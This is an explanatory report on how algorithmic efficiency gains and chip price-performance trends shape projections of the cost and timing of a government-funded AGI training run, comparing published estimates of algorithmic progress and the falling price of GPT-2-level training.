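# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the timing of spending in AGI cost projections

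## What goes into an AGI cost projection

An AGI cost projection estimates the money needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual work. Projections usually estimate how many calculations a computer would have to perform to create the system, then put a price on them. Both the number of calculations and their price fall quickly, because researchers find methods that need fewer calculations for the same result and better chips make each calculation less expensive. The projected cost therefore depends on the start date.

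A treasury asked to fund a national AGI project must decide how much to commit and when to start spending, and each decision depends on the other. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, has already made such a request in the United States. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission asked for multiyear contracting authority and a defence procurement rating that would give AI supplies national priority. It named neither a sum nor a start date, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted the absence of specific funding plans.

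A year later, the Commission's top recommendation was instead a single federal body to handle economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Meanwhile, the idea of a national project had spread. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, noted that the US Department of Energy had repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project.

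### The basic terms

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, podcast host Daniel Filan explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A shop till performs one when it multiplies a price of $2.49 by three. The work per FLOP varies because computers can store numbers with more or fewer digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, while AI developers typically train with shorter formats that chips process faster. FLOP counts are strictly comparable only when they use the same format.

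In a training run, computers adjust the millions or billions of numerical settings inside an AI model until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The run happens once, and the finished model can then be used repeatedly. The total number of FLOP in the run is the model's training compute. The largest run listed in a summary of Epoch AI's findings is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros.

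A capability level is a standard of performance on some set of tasks. When an analyst holds that standard constant and tracks the price of meeting it from year to year, it becomes a fixed capability. The frontier is the set of most capable models in existence at a given date, so it may move while a developer is trying to reach it.

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Our World in Data charts it over time in FLOP per second per dollar. Because this is a rate, the total computation also depends on how long the chips run.

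Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods, such as new model designs and new ways of training, reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. It is separate from improvements in hardware and changes in the price of compute. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Filan that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had been falling roughly threefold a year, a figure used here only for illustration.

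### The cost identity

These terms fit together in one line of arithmetic:

**cost of the training run = compute required with base-year algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since the base year ÷ FLOP per dollar**

The base year is the year the estimator starts from. The algorithmic gain is the cumulative effect of algorithmic progress since then, so three years of threefold annual progress give a gain of 27. Hardware price-performance is measured in FLOP per second per dollar, so it has to be converted to total FLOP per dollar before it can be used in the identity.

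The figures for that conversion come from Berg and Ho. They put Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 2.2×10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per dollar in the 16-bit format. They assumed a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips achieving 40% of their theoretical top speed. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 7.6×10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each dollar of chips. They also assumed a switch to the 8-bit format, which doubles the result to about 1.5×10<sup>17</sup>.

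As an example, suppose that a dollar buys 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in the base year, and that this grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. Suppose also that the goal requires 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with the base year's algorithms, and that algorithmic progress cuts this requirement by a factor of 3 a year. These numbers are invented, but their orders of magnitude are plausible.

| Year of the run | Training compute needed (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost |
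|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.0×10<sup>17</sup> | $100 billion |
| One year later | 3.3×10<sup>27</sup> | 1.5×10<sup>17</sup> | $22 billion |
| Two years later | 1.1×10<sup>27</sup> | 2.25×10<sup>17</sup> | $4.9 billion |
| Three years later | 3.7×10<sup>26</sup> | 3.4×10<sup>17</sup> | $1.1 billion |

The cost falls by a factor of 4.5 with each year of delay. Over two years, better algorithms reduce it by a factor of 9 and better chips by a factor of 2.25. Because algorithms account for most of the savings, the projected total depends heavily on the assumptions about algorithmic progress.

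A treasury that has already fixed its budget can use the same identity to calculate how much compute the money will buy. In the example, $100 billion spent two years after the base year would buy 2.25×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP of physical training compute. By then, algorithms would be nine times as efficient, so the run would be equivalent to one of about 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP using base-year methods. Analysts call this larger number effective compute, meaning physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year.

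One error in applying this formula is to mismatch the base years. If an estimator states the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms and a reader takes it to refer to 2026 algorithms, the reader will overstate the cost 729-fold, assuming algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year. A reader who adjusts for six years of progress that the requirement already includes will understate the cost by the same factor.

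The compute requirement is by far the least certain input. Nobody has built AGI, so any estimate rests on a theory of how much compute it would need, whereas chip prices can be observed.

Timing within the project also affects the cost. A government would buy its chips over time, so Berg and Ho spread the purchases over three years and assumed that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing speed each year as it did the year before. Algorithmic gains don't have to be averaged this way, because a run can use the best methods known when it begins, even on older chips. The estimates above charge the full price of the chips to a single 100-day run, although the chips remain usable afterward. That is right for a treasury that must find the cash, but an accountant who spread the price over several years of use would report a much smaller cost for the same run.

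Finally, the identity covers only the final training run. It omits salaries, the expense of operating the model afterwards, and experiment compute, which is the computing that developers use to test ideas before the final run. A March 2026 newsletter, under Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, puts final training runs at a minority of R&D compute spending. If a national project followed the same pattern, its computing bill for R&D would be more than twice the identity's figure.

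### How fast the inputs are changing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. For each quarter from the start of 2023, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold, across 24 chip models, by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The page was last updated on 5 November 2026, but the data behind this estimate end with the last quarter of 2025.

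Price-performance has improved unevenly. It grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. A treasury that postponed its purchases by a year could therefore gain much more or much less than the 49% average, depending on whether a new generation of chips arrived in that time.

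The 49% rate may be too high to extend far into the future, because it rests on three years of data that contain one large generational jump. Estimates over longer periods are lower. Sevilla gave Filan a figure of about 35% a year, at a constant number format, for the chips used in machine learning over the previous decade or so, and the factor of 1.3 in Berg and Ho's calculation implies 30%. Over five years, speed per dollar would grow by a factor of 3.7 at 30% a year and 7.3 at 49%. For a projection that reaches well into the 2030s, the lower rates seem safer.

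The measure is also narrow. Epoch AI used the top speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real workloads do not reach, and counted the price of the chip but not the server around it. It valued Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which makes their performance per dollar look higher than it would at the price an outside buyer would pay. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) has a similar limit, since its series leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. It also notes that software and algorithmic advances bring speedups independent of better hardware. A projection must therefore count the two kinds of gain separately, as the identity does.

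The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than the compute a dollar of chips buys. On the same trends page, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend for the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold in total. The pace has long been fairly steady. Epoch AI found roughly fourfold annual growth among notable models from 2010 to 2022, and later recommended 4 to 5 times a year as the summary figure for both notable and frontier models.

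These numbers are estimates, because leading developers have become reluctant to publish how much compute they use. Sevilla told Filan that his team estimated the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra in two ways. One estimate used the chips Google probably had and the likely length of the training run. The other compared the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute was known. The two methods roughly agreed, at around 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but Sevilla said the answer could still be off by a factor of five. An error of that size in one model has little effect on a trend that spans four orders of magnitude, but it matters a good deal to a treasury estimating what it would cost to match one particular rival.

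Better chips explain only a modest part of the growth in training compute. Because the factors multiply, they are best compared in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Training compute has been growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and chip performance per dollar by 0.17, about a quarter as much. The rest comes mainly from higher spending and, to a lesser extent, from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

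It is uncertain how long this can last. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, half the growth factor for the largest training runs. If both trends continued, those runs would have to use a growing share of the world's AI chips or take longer.

### Two meanings of "cost"

The cost of training a model with a fixed capability falls over time, while the cost of training a frontier model rises. Sevilla's example of the fall was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that it had cost about $100,000 to train, and in 2024 he trained an equivalent model for about $700. Better chips and algorithms together therefore cut the cost roughly 140-fold in five years, or 2.7-fold a year. Because this is a single case and the starting cost is a guess, it is better evidence that costs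 fall than of how fast they fall.

Building a frontier model has become more expensive because developers have used each gain in efficiency to make a more capable model instead of a cheaper copy of the last one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the cost of running finished models on standard tests. The cost of reaching a given score fell rapidly, but much of the progress on the most advanced tests depended on more expensive models.

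The cost identity applies to both a fixed capability and the frontier. For a fixed capability, the compute requirement in base-year terms is constant, so the cost falls as algorithms and chips improve. At the frontier, the requirement grows. If physical training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Dividing by 3 for algorithms and by 1.49 for chips gives an annual cost increase of about 3.4-fold, close to the 3.5-fold that Epoch AI reports.

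If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today, a government that wanted the same capability in two years would pay about $50 million at the rates from the worked example. Matching whatever the leading developers were training by then would cost about $12 billion, with the cost of frontier runs growing 3.5-fold a year.

The Commission's recommendation contains both a fixed goal and a relative one. It defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest minds at every task. This standard does not depend on what other countries have, so a treasury could cost it as a fixed capability. But the Commission also wanted the programme to race, and to proceed at a pace and scale consistent with US leadership in AGI. Leadership is relative to rivals, so the capability to be costed rises for as long as they keep scaling up their training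 runs.

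## How fast algorithms reduce the compute a capability needs

The worked example of the cost identity assumed that better algorithms cut the compute requirement threefold a year. Published estimates of the rate run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Part of that spread is measurement error, but the researchers also measured different things. Some tracked each year's most capable models, and others tracked the least compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. A treasury that takes a rate from the wrong kind of study will get the wrong budget, even if the study is sound.

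### How researchers estimate a rate

Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a certain score on a standard test. They list the models that reached it, with each model's release date and training compute, and keep those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. A line fitted through the remaining models gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that level.

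Suppose a model released in January 2023 needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach the chosen score, one released a year later needed 2×10<sup>24</sup>, and one released a year after that needed 4×10<sup>23</sup>. The base-10 logarithms of these requirements are 25, about 24.3 and about 23.6. They fall by about 0.7 a year, and 10<sup>0.7</sup> is about 5, so algorithms in this hypothetical example cut the requirement fivefold a year. Analysts use logarithms because a constant yearly factor then appears as a straight line.

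Few models can be compared over a long period, because many developers keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a year or two. With so few data points, one unusual pair of models can produce an absurd estimate of annual savings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, a fivefold saving in one month becomes a saving of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million-fold.

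The alternative is to choose a formula that links performance, compute and date, and fit it to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the estimated rate then depends on the formula.

### Estimates up to 2024

Hernandez and Brown made an influential early estimate for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and worked out how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold. It had halved about every 16 months, a decline of roughly 1.7-fold a year.

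That result depends on the choice of AlexNet as the standard. If the standard had been easier, early models could have met it with a little more compute, and later algorithms would seem to have contributed little. If it had been much harder, early models might never have met it, however much compute they used, and nearly all the progress would look algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval of about 1.8 to 6. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* adopted that rate as its baseline.

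Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, turned to text. They studied pre-training, the main phase of a training run, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss, or average prediction error, from its size and the amount of text:

**loss = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>**

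N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable settings), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors caused by too small a model and too little training text.

The 2024 paper models progress as if each parameter and token became more effective every year, so that a later model performs like a larger one trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), so the two gains multiply. If a year's progress made each parameter 1.5 times as effective and each token twice as effective, a developer could reach the same loss with a third of the compute.

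By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, an efficiency gain of close to threefold a year. The cumulative gain was about 22,000-fold. The 95% interval for the yearly gain, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that developers with more compute may also have better methods, in which case the formula cannot separate the effects of the two on model quality. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the 2024 paper's authors called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and acknowledged that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

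The threefold figure gained credibility because other estimates were similar, but those estimates are weaker evidence for a training rate than they appear. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists Epoch AI's eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold rate from *The Price of Progress*. Amodei's number is only a guess, and *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running finished models, not of training them.

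### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose 2025 work is the *Rosetta Stone* paper, got around the shortage of long-lived tests by joining 38 of them together. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted them to one equation:

**score = S-curve of [slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the test)]**

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, where a test is too hard or too easy to distinguish between models. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, the equation can place two models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

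To separate compute from methods, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. Algorithmic progress appears as a rise in b. Dividing that rise by k and taking the exponential converts it into a saving of compute:

**yearly reduction in compute = e<sup>(yearly rise in b ÷ k)</sup>**

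The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297 ÷ 0.168 is 5.9, so the central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

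The frontier rose 0.55 units a year, close to the 0.57 that the estimate implies. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, and better methods add 0.297. This match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because b is whatever growth compute doesn't explain, but it does mean the estimate attributes recent gains about equally to compute and methods.

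The range around the sixfold figure is wide, from 1-fold to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from twelve models, four from each of three Llama families. The first Llama family gave a k of 0.18 and a rate of 5-fold, Llama 2 gave 0.20 and 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20-fold.

Because k is the denominator of an exponent, small differences in k produce large differences in the rate. If b rises by 0.297 a year, lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the yearly reduction in required compute from 4.4-fold to 11.9-fold. A lower k also makes b rise faster, because less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

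They also followed the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their overall capability. This gave a rate of about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold. The two rates can differ because a developer can top the rankings by spending heavily on compute while using mediocre methods. A treasury could count on the ninefold rate only if its project always had the best existing methods.

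Other versions of the calculation gave different annual efficiency gains. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gave 2.7-fold at the capability frontier, but this approach attributes to compute gains that came from better methods, because later models had more compute as well as better methods. A simple regression on compute and date gave 20-fold. Lines drawn through record-setting models gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Because results from the same dataset vary this much with the method, "several-fold a year" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

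### Gains that grow with the size of the run

These estimates generally assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important algorithmic change of the period.

The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models. They swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, an earlier type of network, to a Transformer with all the modern components cut compute 7.9-fold at this small scale, although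 multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues raised their total to about 76-fold to allow for improvements they did not test, including better data. This is still far below the 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to compute<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer and compute<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM.

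The small difference between these exponents compounds as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss and about 14% of the LSTM's. An LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to match the Transformer's improvement, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 finding that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Earlier advice had favoured increasing model size more. The remaining changes, which save the same proportion of compute at any scale, they put at 2.6-fold. Multiplied together,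 the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

Measured in orders of magnitude, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total efficiency gain, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. The difference might come from better data, better tokenization and many small untested improvements, or from an error in the exponents.

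That error could be large, because the LSTM runs reached only about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, some five orders of magnitude below the 2023 figure. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes the 2024 estimate. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments give good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but much weaker evidence for the 3,360-fold total.

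Algorithmic gains depend on scale, which matters to a treasury because small projects gain less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold improvement a decade of Moore's law would bring, with chip density doubling roughly every two years.

The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. One example is a series of modern Transformers trained with more compute each year, all using a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but it stays at about twofold compared with ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. Part of the historical rate is the growing value of switching from LSTMs to Transformers as runs became larger. A government starting today already has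 the Transformer, so it cannot get that gain again by waiting.

Researchers disagree about how far this undermines a projection. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, treats it as only weak evidence against inferring future progress from past progress. The Epoch AI essay questions whether scale explains everything, because capabilities had kept improving over the preceding year although training compute had grown little. It suggests that better data was a more likely cause.

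Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contribution of data directly. They paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. The 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the 2019 text, while the 2025 model design reduced it 3.7-fold compared with the 2019 design.

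Making both kinds of improvement together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give a factor of 44. Patel and Han called the two kinds mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the compute savings overlap, much as they did in the Transformer experiments.

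Patel and Han's rate is about half the threefold estimate, and they gave several reasons. Small runs miss gains that appear only at scale, and public recipes may not be the best available in each year. They also left out synthetic data, which is training text produced by other models. Correcting some of these omissions would raise the rate for a frontier project. However, careful filtering of text may help a large model less, since it has more capacity to absorb mediocre material. They also argued that much model research made very large runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory, a benefit that a measure of compute saved does not count.

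### Why catching up is faster than leading

A developer that reaches a capability after others usually needs much less compute than they did, a saving called the catch-up gain. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates this gain at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. At every fifth point on the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had set new lows for compute. The estimated annual reduction in compute ranged from about 2-fold at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at 45, with a median of 16-fold. An average weighted by how reliable Scher judged the data at each level to be was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60 in the title.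 Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

One reader objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, the reader withdrew the claim. Grok 3 still shows how the method can mislead. It was the first model in its band of scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered the same band with far less estimated compute, a drop too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

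The reader also pointed out that later models are more likely to owe their scores to preparation for the tests. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Even so, Scher and the reader made fairly similar predictions about the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025. Scher predicted that it would fall 20-fold within a year, and the reader predicted about 13-fold.

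A comparison of two Alibaba models supports a high rate of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, performed better, and took roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. However, Scher used the newer model in its reasoning mode, so part of the gain comes from extra computation when the model runs.

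Much of the catch-up gain comes from the leaders' own work. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using about 3% of its training compute. This is a saving of more than 30-fold if the compute used to train the larger model is excluded. Followers also know that the goal is achievable, and they may learn how the leader achieved it. The leader may have relied on brute force, which makes the next developer's saving look larger.

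None of this helps the developer that goes first. If the best existing model took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distillation can let another developer match it with less compute, but it does not let anyone build a better model with the same 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Scher noted, however, that better algorithms may be especially valuable at the frontier if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns there. Even then, the leader would have no better model to copy.

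The first country to build AGI therefore could not apply the catch-up rate to its budget. A government willing to build it second might be able to, if it could use the leader's models or learn its methods. Leaders can restrict that access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees from Claude.

### What the rates leave out

Studies of past models generally count better data as algorithmic progress because it reduces the compute needed for a given score. But the data cost money. Epoch AI's essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, and that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue. A treasury that uses these rates in the cost identity therefore needs a separate line for data, or it will underestimate the total cost.

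The rates also capture little of what happens after pre-training. Developers now train models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a good result on practice tasks, but they publish little about how much compute this takes. Scher counted only pre-training compute, on the view that later training added less than 10% for most of the models in the data, though Grok 4 used far more. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some tests, though these models cost more to run. That gain cannot be turned into a yearly rate because it was a one-off jump.

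Counting all training compute, including this later stage, the essay's author guessed that efficiency was improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The author was uneasy about this figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two designs that are not very different. Better data and scale-dependent gains might explain some of that difference, but the author was unsure whether they explained all of it. A direct comparison implies a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

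Finally, every rate here covers only the compute in a finished model's training run and, like the cost identity, excludes experiment compute. Scale dependence makes this omission more serious, because an idea that fails in a small trial may succeed in a large run, and vice versa. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer may therefore have to pay for large trials before it gets the savings in the final run.

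### Which estimates a budget may use

Except where noted, the table applies to a government that wants to reach a capability nobody has yet reached. Figures in brackets are the ranges the researchers reported.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute | Use in a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Matching a 2012 image classifier, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | No. It concerns a different kind of model and an early period. |
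| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training language models to a given loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Yes, as a cautious central case. |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training compute for a given capability across 38 tests | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Yes, if the budget also shows the range. |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | The same, following the best methods of each date | 9-fold (3 to 40) | Only as a high case, for a project with the best methods available. |
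| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training gains since LSTMs, extrapolated from small runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | As a low case. Part of the gain comes from larger runs. |
| Patel and Han | Public model designs and text in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold (1.49 to 1.65) | As a low case. It omits later training and gains that need large runs. |
| Epoch AI essay | One author's judgement, covering all training compute | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Only as a high case, because it is a judgement. |
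| MIRI | Matching capabilities that others have already reached, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold (author's expectation 20, range 2 to 200) | Only for a government that plans to follow a leader. |

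## The falling price of a fixed capability

A treasury pays in dollars, so it needs to know how fast the price of a capability falls, as well as how fast its compute requirement falls. It can pay to train a model with the capability or to use one that somebody else has trained. Both prices have fallen quickly, but at different speeds and for partly different reasons.

### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

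Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, but Andrej Karpathy and other programmers have repeatedly trained models of the same standard as GPT-2 and published the time and price. Karpathy also calculated the cost of the original GPT-2 run, which had been roughly estimated at $100,000. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which at $8 per chip per hour comes to about $43,000 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

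| Date | Machine and hourly rent | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips, $256 | 168 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, $28 | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100 chips, $24 | 12 | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 chips, $24 | 3.04 | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 chips, about $24 | 1.65 | about $40 |

The 2024 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes the October 2025 run, which used Karpathy's open-source training program of the same name. The March 2026 record comes from the blog of Apidog, a software vendor, which gives the time and a cost of under $50. The $40 in the table assumes the same rent as in January.

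Over seven years the cost fell about 1,100-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. In January 2026 Karpathy calculated a rate of 2.5-fold a year. If the original run did cost $100,000, the rate would be about 3-fold, so uncertainty about the starting price makes little difference to the rate.

The cost fell 64-fold in the first five years and about 17-fold in the next two. Every run since 2024 has used the same kind of machine at nearly the same rent, so almost all of the later fall came from better methods and data. The target also became easier to hit. In 2024 Karpathy retrained GPT-2 itself, but later runs only had to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which Mintlify describes as an average of 22 tests. Programmers were therefore free to change the model and the training text.

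Like the cost identity, these prices leave out the cost of research and staff. The Reddit user StartledWatermelon objected that the cost of skilled staff had not fallen as much, though an anonymous comment is weak evidence.

### The forecast of a 1,000-fold fall in five years

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a March 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projected a much faster decline, with the cost of training a model at any given level of capability falling roughly 1,000-fold within five years.

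Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Together these give:

**yearly fall in cost = 2<sup>(12 ÷ 8.4)</sup> × 2<sup>(1 ÷ 2.1)</sup> ≈ 2.7 × 1.4 ≈ 3.7**

At that rate, the price would fall about 730-fold in five years, a figure Scharre rounded up. If both doubling times were at the slow end of their 95% intervals, it would fall about 80-fold over the same period, and if both were at the fast end, about 22,000-fold.

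For GPT-4, Scharre started from a cost of $50 million in 2022 and projected that the same capability would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Developers seldom disclose the cost of their runs, so it is hard to find a 2026 run that matched GPT-4 and check the projection directly, but the GPT-2 series allows an indirect check. At Scharre's rate, the cost of a GPT-2-level model would have fallen about 10,000-fold in seven years, to roughly $4. The actual fall was about a ninth as large. At the actual GPT-2 rate, the cost would fall 100-fold to 140-fold in five years.

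GPT-2's price decline may understate the decline for larger models, because some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run. Ho and colleagues later estimated a sixfold yearly saving in compute, which would also imply a faster fall than Scharre forecast. A 1,000-fold decline is therefore plausible for a model like GPT-4, but it remains a projection from 2024 trends. The GPT-2 rate is the better choice for a treasury that wants a rate based on actual spending.

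The forecast also depends on access to new chips and new methods. Scharre noted that leading laboratories had begun to withhold technical details and that, according to one analysis, chips would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. A country that could not buy better chips would have to rely on better algorithms alone, which would cut the cost about 140-fold in five years on Scharre's assumptions.

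### What it costs to use a finished model

Companies that run models for customers charge by the token. The measured price declines are steepest when tracking the cheapest model that reaches a chosen test score. Epoch AI tracked this price on six tests over three years and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

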